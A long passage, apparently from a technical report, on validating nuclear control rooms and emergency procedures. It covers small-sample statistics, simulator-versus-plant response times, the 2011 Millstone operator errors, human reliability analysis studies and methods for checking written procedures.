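Another threat is confounding, in which two factors change together so that nobody can separate their effects. O'Hara and colleagues imagine a below-average crew that receives all the easy scenarios and an above-average crew that receives all the difficult ones. Both succeed, so the design appears sound, but the weaker crew might have failed the difficult scenarios. Assigning scenarios at random would solve this only with many crews. With a few, O'Hara and colleagues recommend giving each crew scenarios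 with a similar range of difficulty.

Always running the easy scenarios first causes a related problem. Crews keep learning during a test, so they know the control room better by the time they reach the difficult scenarios. The results may then hide how badly they would have handled a difficult event at the start. O'Hara and colleagues suggest varying the order, as in this arrangement of scenarios A, B and C:

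| | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Each scenario appears once in each position, but only B ever comes straight after A, so the arrangement doesn't fully control for clues that one scenario may give about the next. With six crews, the team could use all six possible orders and also balance which scenario follows which.

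Expectations can also distort the results. Testers who helped to design the control room may judge it too favourably or give the crew unintended hints, and operators may try to produce the results they think the testers want. O'Hara and colleagues recommend a validation team with some independence from the designers. Where possible, neither the operators nor the staff who deal with them should know the scenario in advance. Staff who play people outside the control room should work from scripted replies. The crews should train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios.

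These precautions can't remove the effect of being in a simulator. Operators there expect something to go wrong, so they are likely to notice a rare fault sooner than they would on an ordinary night shift. They also know that a mistake will not damage a real plant, but being observed may make them avoid risks that they would take at work. O'Hara and colleagues recommend comparing simulator behaviour with behaviour in real plants when possible.

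### Why the starting hypothesis is failure

The statistical analysis starts from the hypothesis that the control room's performance is unacceptable, and the test has to provide evidence against it. O'Hara and colleagues explain that the opposite starting point would favour weak tests, because having fewer crews or noisier data would make it harder to show that anything was wrong, and the design would pass by default.

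This effect can be large. Suppose a control room is acceptable if no more than 5% of crews would fail a certain scenario, and the team tests six crews. If the team assumes the design is acceptable and applies the usual 5% significance level, it will reject the design only when at least two of the six crews fail. A control room in which one crew in five would fail has about a 66% chance of passing this test.

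Six successes are not enough if the team starts by assuming that the design is unacceptable. They are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, by the formula for a run with no failures. The team would need 59 crews, all successful, to show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% would fail. Few plants could supply that many, and the calculation covers only one scenario.

### Margin and judgement

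O'Hara and Wachtel give two reasons why firm statistics are hard to obtain. A validation has to cover many operating conditions, so it produces few results for each. Crews can also keep a plant safe in different ways, so the average may not match any crew's strategy, and departing from it may not be a fault. O'Hara and colleagues mention operators who exceed a prescribed rate of change in the reactor to prevent an automatic shutdown.

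When there are too few crews for a firm statistical result, the margin between their performance and the limit matters. Suppose six crews take 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 minutes to complete an action with a limit of 20 minutes. If the crews are a random sample and such times follow a bell curve, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of crews would finish within about 15 minutes. Counting six passes would support a much weaker conclusion, because it ignores how far inside the limit each crew finished. If the limit were 13 minutes, all six crews would still pass, but the calculation would no longer support the conclusion that at least 95% of crews would meet the limit. O'Hara and colleagues list narrow margins among the main threats to the statistical conclusion, along with small samples and noisy data.

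The result depends heavily on the assumption that the times follow a bell curve. A crew that misdiagnoses the accident might take 40 minutes, and six ordinary times give little information about how often that would happen. When a statistical test's assumptions don't hold, O'Hara and Wachtel allow the team to compare the spread of the results with the limit and judge whether the margin is large enough. The team has to document its reasons and check whether different measures support the same conclusion, since a crew that responds quickly but under a very high workload may not have succeeded comfortably.

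This is a reasonable response to the shortage of crews, but it relies heavily on judgement. O'Hara and colleagues give no general figure for a sufficient margin and acknowledge that the number of crews is also a matter of judgement. They suggest that fewer crews may be enough when automation performs most of the tasks, or when selection and training have made the operators very similar. Both suggestions are sensible, but an applicant could also use them to justify a small test.

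When a crew fails, evaluators must also judge whether the cause was the design, a flaw in the test or a sample too small to give a reliable estimate. A team that wants the design to pass has a motive to blame the test. O'Hara and colleagues require a team that finds a flaw in the test to correct the method and repeat the trials. They also want someone independent to check all the analyses, because people tend to recheck unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

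Even a well-run validation may not predict how the finished plant will perform, because the builders may depart from the tested design and a simulator test doesn't normally include the plant's safety culture. O'Hara and colleagues therefore treat validation as one part of a safety evaluation that also draws on design analyses, tests of the actual plant and its later operating record.

### Validation in several stages

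The NRC applies this framework through NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), which its staff use to review how applicants have designed for human operators. In the verification and validation element, applicants choose a sample of operating conditions, check the design against the operators' tasks, run the integrated system validation and resolve the problems they find.

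Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, object that the industry has put too much emphasis on the final test. They compare integrated system validation to a factory acceptance test, in which a buyer checks finished equipment before taking delivery. A single test at the end suits a plant that opens with a completely new control room, but most American plants were replacing old instruments with digital ones step by step. A plant may modernise over several shutdowns, and between them its operators use a temporary mixture of old and new equipment that a test of the finished control room would not cover.

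At the NEA workshop, O'Hara described a phased approach, in which the team validates the design at several points during development. The designers of two large reactors, the APWR and the APR1400, had already used it. Problems found early are easier to solve well, and O'Hara thought this might make the approach attractive to regulators as well as designers. He said teams still had to work out where one phase ends and the next begins, how to keep each phase a genuine validation rather than another design exercise, how to combine the results, and how far they can rely on a test of a related design.

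Results from different stages can't simply be added together. An early test may use an incomplete simulator, so its results carry over only if the missing parts wouldn't have affected the crew. A later change to the displays can also make an earlier success irrelevant. And if the same six crews take part in three stages, the team has still sampled only six crews, who now know the design better than their colleagues do. O'Hara and colleagues warned in 1997 against using participants from earlier evaluations, but this may be hard to avoid at a plant with few crews. Validation in stages is a good way to find faults while designers can still fix them, but it does much less to solve the shortage of crews in the final test.

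Boring and Lau propose combining the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence can come from expert reviews against design standards, operators' comments on early versions and full simulator trials, and the quality of data each needs depends on the stage of the design. They report that discussions at the NEA workshop repeatedly returned to the idea of "reasonable confidence" in both the design and its validation. They acknowledge that regulators demand conclusive results, which the available methods may not always provide.

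### The current guidance

The newest edition of NUREG-0711 on the NRC's list, which was last updated in April 2025, is Revision 3, from November 2012. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues still refer to that edition in Revision 4 of NUREG-0700, the NRC's companion guidelines for reviewing displays and controls, published in January 2026. O'Hara told the NEA workshop that the criteria for integrated system validation dated from 1997 and that, despite periodic updates, nobody had done further research on them since. Experts who ranked eleven possible topics for new NRC guidance had put validation first.

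The NRC has since changed how its staff decide what to review, issuing interim guidance in March 2026, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), for adjusting each review to the plant. A version of this guidance for the agency's new licensing framework, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, explains that new reactors will differ widely from those now operating. It directs reviewers to the parts of each design that matter most to safety and are likely to make operators' actions difficult. This could save work on a simple reactor whose safety depends little on its crew, but validation may become more demanding for other new plants. O'Hara pointed out that one crew may monitor and control several small reactors at once, and that the validation team might then need a simulator that models all of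 them together, particularly if the reactors share systems.

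## How operators' performance in simulators compares with real events

O'Hara and colleagues recommended comparing crews' behaviour in simulators with their behaviour in real plants where possible. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had already tried this in an NRC-funded programme in the early 1980s. In *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, Beare, Dorris and colleagues (1983) compared operators' response times to abnormal events in simulators with those in plant records, to help engineers apply simulator results to real plants with more confidence. The NRC lists their report among the work on training simulators that followed the Three Mile Island accident.

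### Response times in simulators and plants

The NRC needed data on operators' response times to support ANSI-N660, a draft industry standard for deciding which safety actions a plant could leave to its operators and which it should automate. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) explains how a designer calculates the time operators have to act. The designer starts with the time by which a safety function must be complete, then subtracts the time the equipment needs and the time before the first alarm. For example, if emergency cooling must be working within 20 minutes, the pumps and valves take 4 minutes and the alarm sounds after 1, the operators have 15 minutes. A designer who overestimates how fast operators respond may assign them an action that should be automated.

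An early study for the programme found very few response times from real plant emergencies. It suggested relying mainly on simulators and using the available plant data to calibrate the results. The researchers measured the time from the first sign of trouble to the first correct manual action by anyone in the crew. This shows when someone began to respond correctly, but not whether the crew understood the event or got it under control.

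The simulator data covered both main types of American reactor. In a boiling-water reactor, water turns to steam in the reactor vessel, while a pressurised-water reactor keeps that water liquid and uses its heat to boil a separate supply. The researchers tested 24 boiling-water crews on 10 event sequences and 34 pressurised-water crews on 21. The crews didn't know which events they would face. The researchers told them to respond as they would in a working plant and asked them not to discuss the events with other operators.

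For the plant data, a team from Memphis State University searched plants' reports to the NRC for similar events. According to Krois and Haas, researchers then visited the plants, reconstructed each event from the logs and worked out the response times.

Experienced boiling-water operators responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the plant records, and their times varied less. In the first results for pressurised-water reactors, by contrast, relatively inexperienced operators took at least as long in the simulator as operators typically took in the plants. But when the researchers used records from the plant that the simulator copied, the times in the two settings were closer.

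The correction suggests that the original pressurised-water result depended partly on which plants supplied the records. Crew experience may also have affected it, because the simulator crews were relatively inexperienced and the plant crews may have had more experience. Applying the boiling-water figure elsewhere would require the same kind of check, with the same plant and similar operators in both settings. Krois and Haas call the findings "suggestive, though certainly not conclusive".

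The plant records were also poor. Some event reports had misleading titles or lacked the times of important actions, and plants differed in which records they kept. Operators usually rounded times in handwritten logs to the nearest minute, and often wrote the entries from memory afterwards. If the times of both the alarm and the response are rounded, the interval between them can be wrong by almost a minute. An error that large would matter much more for a 20-second response than for a 20-minute one.

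Selective reporting could have made the plant crews look slower than they were. A crew that dealt with a disturbance quickly may have left nothing serious enough to report, so the records may have contained a larger share of slow responses than actually occurred. The simulator recorded every crew. This selection might explain part of the sixfold difference, but nobody can tell how much from the reported results.

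### Expecting an emergency

Krois and Haas suggest that the simulator crews responded quickly because they expected trouble, an effect that O'Hara and colleagues later warned about. The experiments took place during regular training, where operators could reasonably expect emergencies, so hiding the particular event from them would not remove this effect.

This explanation is plausible, but the Oak Ridge experiments didn't test it. To test it, researchers would have to vary how much the operators expected an emergency, perhaps by running long simulator shifts in which nothing usually went wrong. Such sessions would be expensive, and utilities were already lending the simulators and operators for free.

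The Oak Ridge researchers also thought the simulated events lacked the variety of circumstances that surround real ones. In a plant, an alarm may sound while one operator is on the telephone and another is dealing with a maintenance team. This could explain why the plant times were longer and varied so much.

The difference between simulator and plant also depended on the kind of event. In the plants, crews typically took much longer to respond to problems that developed slowly than to sudden ones, and their times varied much more. The simulator times didn't show this pattern. Multiplying them all by six or seven therefore wouldn't correct them, and even comparing a sudden event with a slow one in the same simulator could be misleading.

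Severity didn't seem to affect response times in the simulator either. The draft standard had assumed that operators would need extra time to get over the shock of a rare and severe event. That assumption may be wrong, or a simulated accident may not be very shocking, and the simulator data alone can't show which.

### Effects on a safety deadline

A difference in typical response time can have a much larger effect on the chance of missing a deadline. The simulator times fitted a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow. The Oak Ridge researchers found that the time exceeded by 5% of responses was, on average, about five times the median. The table below uses this ratio in an invented example where operators must act within 10 minutes, and assumes that every response takes six times as long in the plant as in the simulator.

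| | Median response | Slowest 5% take more than | Crews that miss the 10-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 0.9% |
| Plant | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 30% |

The typical crew meets the deadline in both settings, but the failure rate rises from less than 1% in the simulator to almost a third in real events. The increase would be much smaller with a deadline of several hours. The simulator result might therefore be enough to justify a manual action with plenty of time to spare, but not one with a tight deadline.

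Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in an earlier report with the same main title, found that operators in the boiling-water reactor simulator generally responded within the time that the draft standard allowed. If crews in the plant took six times as long, they could exceed the limits for some of those actions. The results would still help identify actions that are too slow even in the simulator, since crews who can't meet a deadline when they expect an emergency seem unlikely to meet it in an unexpected one.

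In the Oak Ridge simulator experiments, operators left out about 5% of the required actions, and Krois and Haas report no apparent relationship between error rates and response times. A sixfold correction for speed therefore can't be used to correct error rates for real events.

### A successful rehearsal at Millstone

In February 2011, a crew at Unit 2 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut prepared to test the valves that control steam flow to the main turbine. The plant ran this test every three months, but crews worked in rotation and this one hadn't done it for many months. Two days before the test, the crew rehearsed it on the plant's full-scale simulator, with a second person checking each operator's actions, and the rehearsal succeeded. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned on nuclear safety, described the rehearsal in *Fission Stories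 #58* (2011). The group's annual report on nuclear safety (2012) gave the same account, citing an NRC document.

On 12 February the crew reduced the real reactor's power from 100% to 88% and began the test. According to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding* (2011), an operator saw the steam pressure at the turbine rise and tried to lower it, but pressed INCREASE instead of DECREASE. When the pressure didn't fall, he pressed INCREASE three more times before pressing DECREASE twice. Lochbaum describes the control as a switch turned the wrong way, and adds that the operator's checker and the control-room supervisor thought the first movement was correct.

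More steam flowed to the turbine, which made the reactor's power rise. Other members of the crew then made the problem worse:

- A valve that let steam bypass the turbine closed automatically in response to the rising power. The shift manager ordered an operator to reopen it, which increased the power further.
- The shift manager also noticed that the reactor's cooling water was getting colder. He ordered another operator to withdraw some control rods, which raised the power again.
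- The operator who withdrew the rods thought he was seeing minor fluctuations in power. Four times he raised the limit at which the reactor would shut down automatically, and he told nobody.

Power settled at 96% three minutes after the test began. According to the NRC, resetting the limit had prevented an automatic shutdown, although the reactor didn't need one to avoid fuel damage. The NRC rated the finding White, meaning low to moderate safety significance. In a news release, the NRC (2011) said it had found no effect on plant safety.

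Many people were watching, but the crew shared too little information. At a meeting with the plant's owner, Dominion, an NRC official said the others hadn't known somebody was raising the power, according to *'Unacceptable' mistakes made* in the local newspaper, The Day. The unit supervisor said he had been working closely with two colleagues and was "woefully out of communication with the rest of the team". A checker provides little protection if he makes the same mistake as the operator, and the rest of the crew can't correct an error they don't know about.

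### What the rehearsal could have shown

A false clearance followed the Millstone rehearsal, but this doesn't prove that the simulator was inaccurate. Suppose a crew would make a serious mistake in this test one time in ten, in both the simulator and the plant. It would have a 90% chance of getting through one rehearsal. Even with a perfect simulator, it would have a 9% chance of succeeding in the rehearsal and then failing in the plant.

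Lochbaum (2016) wrote in *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* that the crew had rehearsed "a few times". A few rehearsals would have helped only a little. By the formula for a run with no failures, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and three successes with a rate of up to 63%. A crew that fails one time in ten would have to rehearse 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, and that many rehearsals would probably change how well the crew performed.

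A single successful simulator run can be good evidence that a crew is able to complete a procedure in time, provided that the simulator models the plant correctly, but it doesn't show how often crews will succeed. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, also in 2011, engineers discovered that heat from an accident could disable part of a backup cooling system. Operators revised their emergency procedures to cool the reactor without that part. NRC inspectors watched operators use the new procedures on the plant's simulator and concluded that the approach could work, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

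A rehearsal that goes well also leaves much of the procedure untested. Dominion later found that Millstone's instructions for the valve test didn't say when to stop it. The NRC found no rule against resetting the shutdown limit during an unexpected change in power. A crew that kept the steam flow steady would not have needed either of these missing instructions.

Lochbaum proposes adding operators' mistakes to simulator training, as instructors already do with equipment failures. An instructor could secretly ask one operator to press the wrong button, INCREASE, and then see whether the checker objected and how the crew responded. This would quickly reveal a crew that was bad at recovering from mistakes, though it wouldn't show how often operators press the wrong button. If a crew missed half of such errors, ten trials would almost certainly expose the weakness, whereas ordinary rehearsals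 might never include the error. The proposal seems sensible, but operators who know about it may check each other more carefully in the simulator than they do at work.

### The repeat at Unit 3

Dominion's investigation concluded that managers had seen weaknesses in the Unit 2 crews but failed to correct them. The programme for managing crew performance was informal and inconsistent. Assessments after the event also found some poor performance in other crews, which suggests that the February error wasn't just bad luck. A single rehearsal had given little indication of these problems, but the plant already had evidence of them from observing its crews.

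The investigators concluded that the weakness extended to every crew at Unit 2. In a first look at training data from Unit 3, a separate reactor on the same site, they didn't find the same level of weakness, and they recommended a more detailed review. On 23 November 2011, Unit 3 also had an unintended power increase, during a turbine valve test. The NRC's *Millstone Generating Station* (2012), a report on a follow-up inspection, states that power rose from 25% to 33%, but also describes this as a 6% increase. Dominion classified the event as a repeat of the one in February.

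One event can't prove that the Unit 3 crews were as weak as those at Unit 2, but the more reassuring training data hadn't ruled out the same problem. Dominion's investigation of the second event found that the operations department hadn't properly made the main correction identified after the first. It also blamed supervisors for not enforcing the required standards among operators. The NRC inspectors thought that Dominion might have found this cause earlier if it had asked why its performance programme was ineffective.

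The NRC later issued a violation because the correction hadn't prevented a repeat. The NRC's *Millstone 2 1Q/2013 Plant Inspection Findings* (2013) records that the violation was rated Green, meaning very low safety significance. By September 2012, the inspectors considered the combined corrections after three operating events in 2011 reasonable. In one of those events, in June, Unit 2 had shut down automatically after a problem with its water pumps. Dominion judged that its corrections had become effective only after November, based on the following six months of operation.

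### Predicting errors with human reliability analysis

Because serious accidents are rare, risk assessors use human reliability analysis, methods for estimating the probability that a crew will fail at a particular action. An analyst might consider how much time the crew has, how clear the procedure is and how hard the event is to diagnose. The analyst then turns these judgements into a probability for the plant's overall risk calculation.

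Two large studies checked such predictions against crews in simulators. The International HRA Empirical Study used the Halden Reactor Project's research simulator in Norway. Nearly every method had only one team of analysts, so the researchers couldn't easily tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the people using it. A later American study gave most methods to two teams each. In that study, nine teams predicted the performance of four crews on a plant's own training simulator (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*).

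The crews' results varied greatly between actions. All four crews failed the hardest action, which came after the plant had lost cooling water for several components and for the seals of its main pumps. Three crews failed another action, and none failed a third action. The three crews with results for the easiest action all succeeded.

Most methods ranked the actions in roughly the right order of difficulty. For most actions, teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. One team could therefore predict a 1% chance of failure and another 10%, although that sounds close in this field. Many teams also underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action. Liao and colleagues think some hadn't analysed how the event would unfold, while others had drawn the wrong conclusions from interviews with plant staff.

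The study had too few crews to check the probabilities closely. Zero failures in four attempts is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, so that result could fit a wide range of predictions. The study also used stricter limits for some actions than an ordinary risk assessment would, to make success or failure clear. Its failure counts therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of how often crews would fail in the plant.

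Liao and colleagues suggest that predictions may have varied less in the American study than in the Halden study because analysts had learned from the earlier work, knew more about American crews and could visit the plant. The American study also helped to check whether findings from Halden's research simulator applied to crews in the United States, but it compared one simulator with another. Neither study tested predictions against real accidents, so a method could do well in both and still predict crews' performance in a real accident poorly.

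Some of the methods depend heavily on the time available to the crew. Liao and colleagues warn that, with these methods, a small change in the estimated time can greatly change the predicted failure rate. If crews react more slowly in real plants than in simulators, as the Oak Ridge boiling-water results suggest, a method that accurately predicts simulator performance may underestimate the failure rate in real events.

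### Larger databases and the missing comparison

More recent work has tried to make up for the shortage of crews by collecting data from many simulator sessions. The NRC developed SACADA, a database that records how licensed operators perform in simulator training. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX, a system for extracting human reliability data from simulator records. If many plants record the same kinds of tasks consistently, analysts can estimate error rates that they couldn't estimate from four crews.

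These records should be especially useful for errors caused by the equipment itself. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports a small experiment on digital control-room displays in which nearly identical labels, such as "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001", were confused. Three of the 22 errors involved choosing the wrong window or button. A simulator can copy a confusing label exactly, so there is good reason to expect the same confusion in the plant. There is less reason to expect the same error rate when the cause is fatigue, surprise or poor communication.

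Even with a large simulator database, researchers need error rates from real operation to measure the sim-to-real gap. In a simulator, they can count every attempt at a task and every mistake. Plant event reports mostly cover mistakes that had consequences and leave out many that someone caught in time. They also rarely record how many times crews did the same task correctly. An error rate based on reported mistakes and a guess at the number of attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

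In 1985 the Oak Ridge researchers were still collecting plant data for their latest pressurised-water experiment, this time only from the plant that the simulator copied, which allowed a better comparison. But their published calibration concerned response times, and the Halden and American studies compared predictions with how crews performed in simulators. None of these results gives a factor for converting simulator error rates into rates for real events.

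Routine tests may be the easiest place to begin the comparison, because plants schedule them and know how many they have done. But a reactor that tests its turbine valves every three months does only 40 tests in ten years. If crews made one serious error in those 40 tests, the true error rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 13%. Researchers would need to combine records from many similar plants and include the mistakes that operators caught, not just those that changed the reactor's power.

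## Walkthroughs and other checks on written procedures

The missing instructions at Millstone were faults in the written procedure. Plants have several other ways to find such faults, most of them cheaper than a simulator run. In August 1982, the NRC published NUREG-0899, *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures*, which explains how plants should write and check emergency procedures.

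Each plant then had to send the NRC its technical guidelines, a style guide for its procedure writers, and its plans for checking the procedures and training operators to use them. The technical guidelines had to let operators stabilise the plant without first identifying the accident. Such guidelines might have helped the operator at Three Mile Island whose procedure covered only the accidents its designers had foreseen.

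The NRC reviewed these plans and left the procedures themselves to later inspections. Its *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages* (1985) argues that a single review of finished procedures would give no assurance about later revisions. NRC staff listed what verification and validation had to establish and the methods they expected plants to use, but they declined to define the two terms because the nuclear industry used them inconsistently.

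| What the checks should establish | Desk review | Group discussion | Control-room walkthrough | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure matches the technical guidelines | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It follows the style guide | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It matches the plant's equipment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it copies the plant |
| Operators can follow it without confusion, delay or error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
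| It suits the smallest permitted crew and its training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It will work in an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The staff also expected computer modelling or analysis to check that the procedures agreed with the technical guidelines. The check against the plant's equipment was supposed to include equipment outside the control room, but the only walkthroughs on the list take place inside it. Plants also had to check whatever the simulator exercises left out, but the staff let them choose the method.

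### Checking one step in five ways

Suppose an emergency procedure includes the step "Send a field operator to open valve V-214 by hand." The valve lets backup water into a cooling system, and engineers have calculated that it must be open within 22 minutes of the start of the accident. The tag on the valve reads V-241, which the procedure's writer didn't know.

In a desk review, one person compares the procedure with drawings, technical requirements and the style guide. Brune and Weinstein's *Checklist for Evaluating Emergency Procedures Used in Nuclear Power Plants* (1981) gave NRC inspectors 38 questions to mark yes, no or not applicable in such a review. They based the checklist on 890 reports of events involving operator errors between 1975 and 1978. The inspector checks, for example, that steps contain no more than 1.5 actions on average, and that the procedure covers what to do if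 equipment is outside its proper range. The valve step would do well, since it has one action and one valve number. If the drawing also has V-214, the reviewer can't discover a mismatch with the tag on the valve itself.

In a table-top discussion, operators, engineers and procedure writers talk through the step, and someone records their questions and disagreements. They may notice that the wording is ambiguous, or that the night shift has nobody free to send. A field operator might remember that the door to the valve room has had a lock since last year. But the discussion depends on what people remember, and if everyone calls the valve "the backup feed", they may not check its number.

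In a control-room walkthrough, an operator acts out each step at the panels while an observer compares the names and units in the procedure with those on the equipment. At sites with several reactors, the NRC wanted separate walkthroughs wherever the reactors differed in their equipment, labels or layout. For the valve step, a walkthrough can confirm that the control room has a gauge showing whether the water is flowing, but it can't reveal anything about the valve, which is in another building.

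Eight further questions from Brune and Weinstein require a walkthrough with a senior reactor operator. The inspector records whether the operator performs any critical action that the procedure omits, can find each item promptly and has enough time. Brune and Weinstein gave six of these eight questions their highest grade, which is for defects most likely to lead to errors, but gave it to only ten of the 38 desk questions. They still regard the walkthrough as partial evidence. An inspector has to make assumptions about other operators' training to judge whether a procedure is detailed enough, and an experienced operator may easily find a gauge that the procedure describes badly.

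A simulator run adds time pressure and a simulated plant that responds to the crew's actions. The whole crew takes part while evaluators record their times and mistakes. This is the only one of the five checks that can show how soon a busy crew will reach the valve step. But the simulator has no pipework, so the instructor plays the field operator, waits eight minutes and opens the valve in the software. If the crew give the order nine minutes into the accident, the water arrives at minute 17, with five minutes to spare. The wrong tag doesn't affect the run, because the instructor knows which valve the crew mean.

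The remaining check is a plant walkdown, in which a field operator follows the route to the equipment with the procedure in hand. An observer times the trip and notes any obstacles. In this example, the door is locked, a new barrier blocks the usual corridor and the emergency lights don't reach the valve. The operator also spends two minutes looking for a tag that doesn't exist.

| Time in minutes | Simulator's assumption | Plant walkdown |
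|---|---|---|
| Take the order and collect tools | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch a key | 0 | 4 |
| Walk to the valve | 4 | 6 |
| Find the right valve | 0 | 2 |
| Turn the handwheel | 3 | 3 (estimate) |
| Total | 8 | 16 |

With the longer delay, the valve would open at minute 25, three minutes too late. The plant can keep a key in the control room, correct the tag and add a light. These changes would cut the trip to 10 minutes. The simulator crew should then repeat the scenario with the new delay, because the reactor will be in a worse state when the water arrives than in the first run.

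The time for turning the handwheel is still an estimate, because the operator doesn't open the valve while the plant is running. A valve that nobody has moved for years may be too stiff to turn, and staff can check this only by opening it during a shutdown. Checking the whole step therefore requires a desk review and discussion of the wording and staffing, a control-room check of the gauge, a walkdown, a test of the valve, and a simulator run that uses the measured delay.

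### Accident conditions outside the control room

Even after the corrections, the crew would have only three minutes to spare. If accident conditions slowed the field operator's 10-minute trip by more than 30%, the valve would open too late. Steam might make the corridor unbearably hot, or radiation might force the operator to take another route or prevent the trip. A frightened operator might hurry and turn the wrong handwheel. Another procedure might call for the same person at the same time.

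Engineers can estimate the radiation dose in advance, and the field operator can practise in protective clothing with the lights off. A plant could also have the operator walk the real route while the crew wait in the simulator, which would put some pressure on both. Nobody can ethically recreate the danger, though, so the plant needs a generous time margin or a design that doesn't depend on the trip, such as a valve the crew can open from the control room.

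NRC inspectors found similar faults in real procedures. In early 1988 the NRC suspended its checks on whether plants were following their approved plans and concentrated on whether the procedures were technically sound and usable. After inspections between October 1988 and September 1991, the NRC (1992) reported that some plants had improved but that most inspections had still raised technical concerns. Some procedures called for actions that accident conditions or failed equipment would make impossible. Others required equipment that operators couldn't reach or that wasn't in place. The inspectors listed inadequate verification and validation among the underlying weaknesses.

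These findings show that an approved plan for checking procedures hadn't been enough to prevent these faults, though they don't show how common each one was. Inspectors later looked more closely at the work itself. For example, the NRC (1994) sent a team to the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina to verify, among other things, that operators could carry out the specified actions with the existing equipment. The NRC's *Operating and Emergency Operating Procedures* (2002), a draft revision of its review plan, explicitly included procedures that operators use out in the plant.

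Kolaczkowski's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) contains the NRC's separate guidance for actions that operators take by hand after a fire. One plant's review under this guidance, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, includes plans of the fire areas and photographs of the equipment that operators would have to handle. With a photograph of the valve in the invented example, anyone could have spotted the wrong tag from a desk.

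### Nine Mile Point's plan

The *Emergency Operating Procedure Validation Program Plan* (Operations Engineering, Inc., 1986) for Unit 1 of the Nine Mile Point plant in New York centers on simulator tests. One ordinary shift of operators takes an introductory course on the new procedures, then works through 25 scenarios over three days. Evaluators compare the crew's actions with a list of expected actions and write down every deviation, such as a missed caution or a misread step. After each scenario, the operators fill in a questionnaire and discuss their answers with the evaluators. For every problem, the team must either propose a correction or justify making no change.

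The consultants designed the scenarios by tracing the paths that an operator could take through the procedures, then choosing faults whose symptoms would lead a crew down each path. They also included steps that people had misunderstood in earlier checks. This is a good way to exercise all the major parts of a set of procedures, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of accidents. If the crew failed in one of the 25 scenarios, that wouldn't show that crews would fail in 4% of real accidents.

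Five of the scenarios are marked as talkthroughs, which the consultants used for steps they couldn't test well by simulation. In one, the instructor freezes the simulator a minute after a steam pipe breaks, reads out a water level and a pressure, and has the operators demonstrate and describe what they would do. This tests whether the operators understand the instruction, but not whether they would have noticed those readings among all the others or acted on them in time.

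In some scenarios the instructor also supplies the outcome of an action. When a relief valve sticks open, the instructor simulates pulling its fuses and tells the crew that the valve is still open. Later in one of these scenarios, the instructor announces that an emergency cooling valve is now open. Operations Engineering, Inc. could learn from these runs how the crew would respond to the reported outcomes, but not whether anyone could have found the right fuses or opened the cooling valve in time.

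### Krško's revised procedures

The Krško plant in Slovenia had installed equipment for accidents more severe than its original design covered and revised its emergency procedures to use it. The plant expected the changes to add a lot of work for its field operators. It hired Tecnatom, a Spanish engineering company, to check twenty of the procedures. *Experiences in Systematic Approach to Procedures Validation in Simulator*, by three Tecnatom engineers (Moyano de las Heras, Arroyo Zapata and Hervás Martín, 2021), describes a desk review with checklists, an analysis of the new tasks and an integrated system validation on the plant's full simulator.

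For each scenario, Tecnatom drew a diagram with a column for each member of the control-room crew, another for the people working elsewhere in the plant, and time running down the page. The diagram shows when two procedures need the same field operator at once, or when the control-room crew have to wait for somebody to finish a job outside the control room. These problems are easy to miss when checking one step at a time. In the published example, the plant loses electrical power and reactor coolant together, and the response needs four field operators and three firefighters as well as the control-room crew.

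The plant supplied estimated times for the field actions. Moyano de las Heras and colleagues don't describe anyone timing the routes on foot, so the diagrams may contain the same kind of error as the eight-minute delay in the valve example. They worried about staffing for the most demanding field actions and about time limits with little margin, and observers watched these points closely during the simulator runs.

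Two shifts of licensed operators ran the scenarios and met every acceptance criterion, including all the time limits. This is encouraging, but two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, by the formula for a run with no failures. Tecnatom also reported on its own work, and a list of the individual problems it found would have been more informative than the overall result. The plant accepted most of the comments from the desk review and the analysis, whereas the simulator runs led mainly to suggestions to polish some steps and give operators more training. The cheaper checks seem to have found many of the faults before the crews reached the simulator.

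### Testing procedures with a simulated operator

Crews are scarce and their time is expensive, so researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have tried replacing the operator in these checks with software. Their program, HUNTER, was originally a tool for human reliability analysis. *HUNTER Procedure Performance Predictor* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a version, then still in development, for testing new procedures. It was intended for digital control rooms, whose first procedures can't draw on years of use in working plants.

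A procedure writer enters the steps into HUNTER, and the program works through them on a simulated plant. It reads the plant's condition, takes an action, waits for the plant to respond and continues from the new state. This feedback matters because a 30-second delay may change what the operator has to do next. The program also varies the virtual operator's performance at random and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or multitasking, which may make the operator more likely to skip a step.

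HUNTER can repeat a scenario far more often than a human crew could. On a simplified simulator called Rancor, it can run a 20-minute scenario 500 times in less than a minute. Most full training simulators can't run much faster than real time, so the same 500 runs would take about 167 hours.

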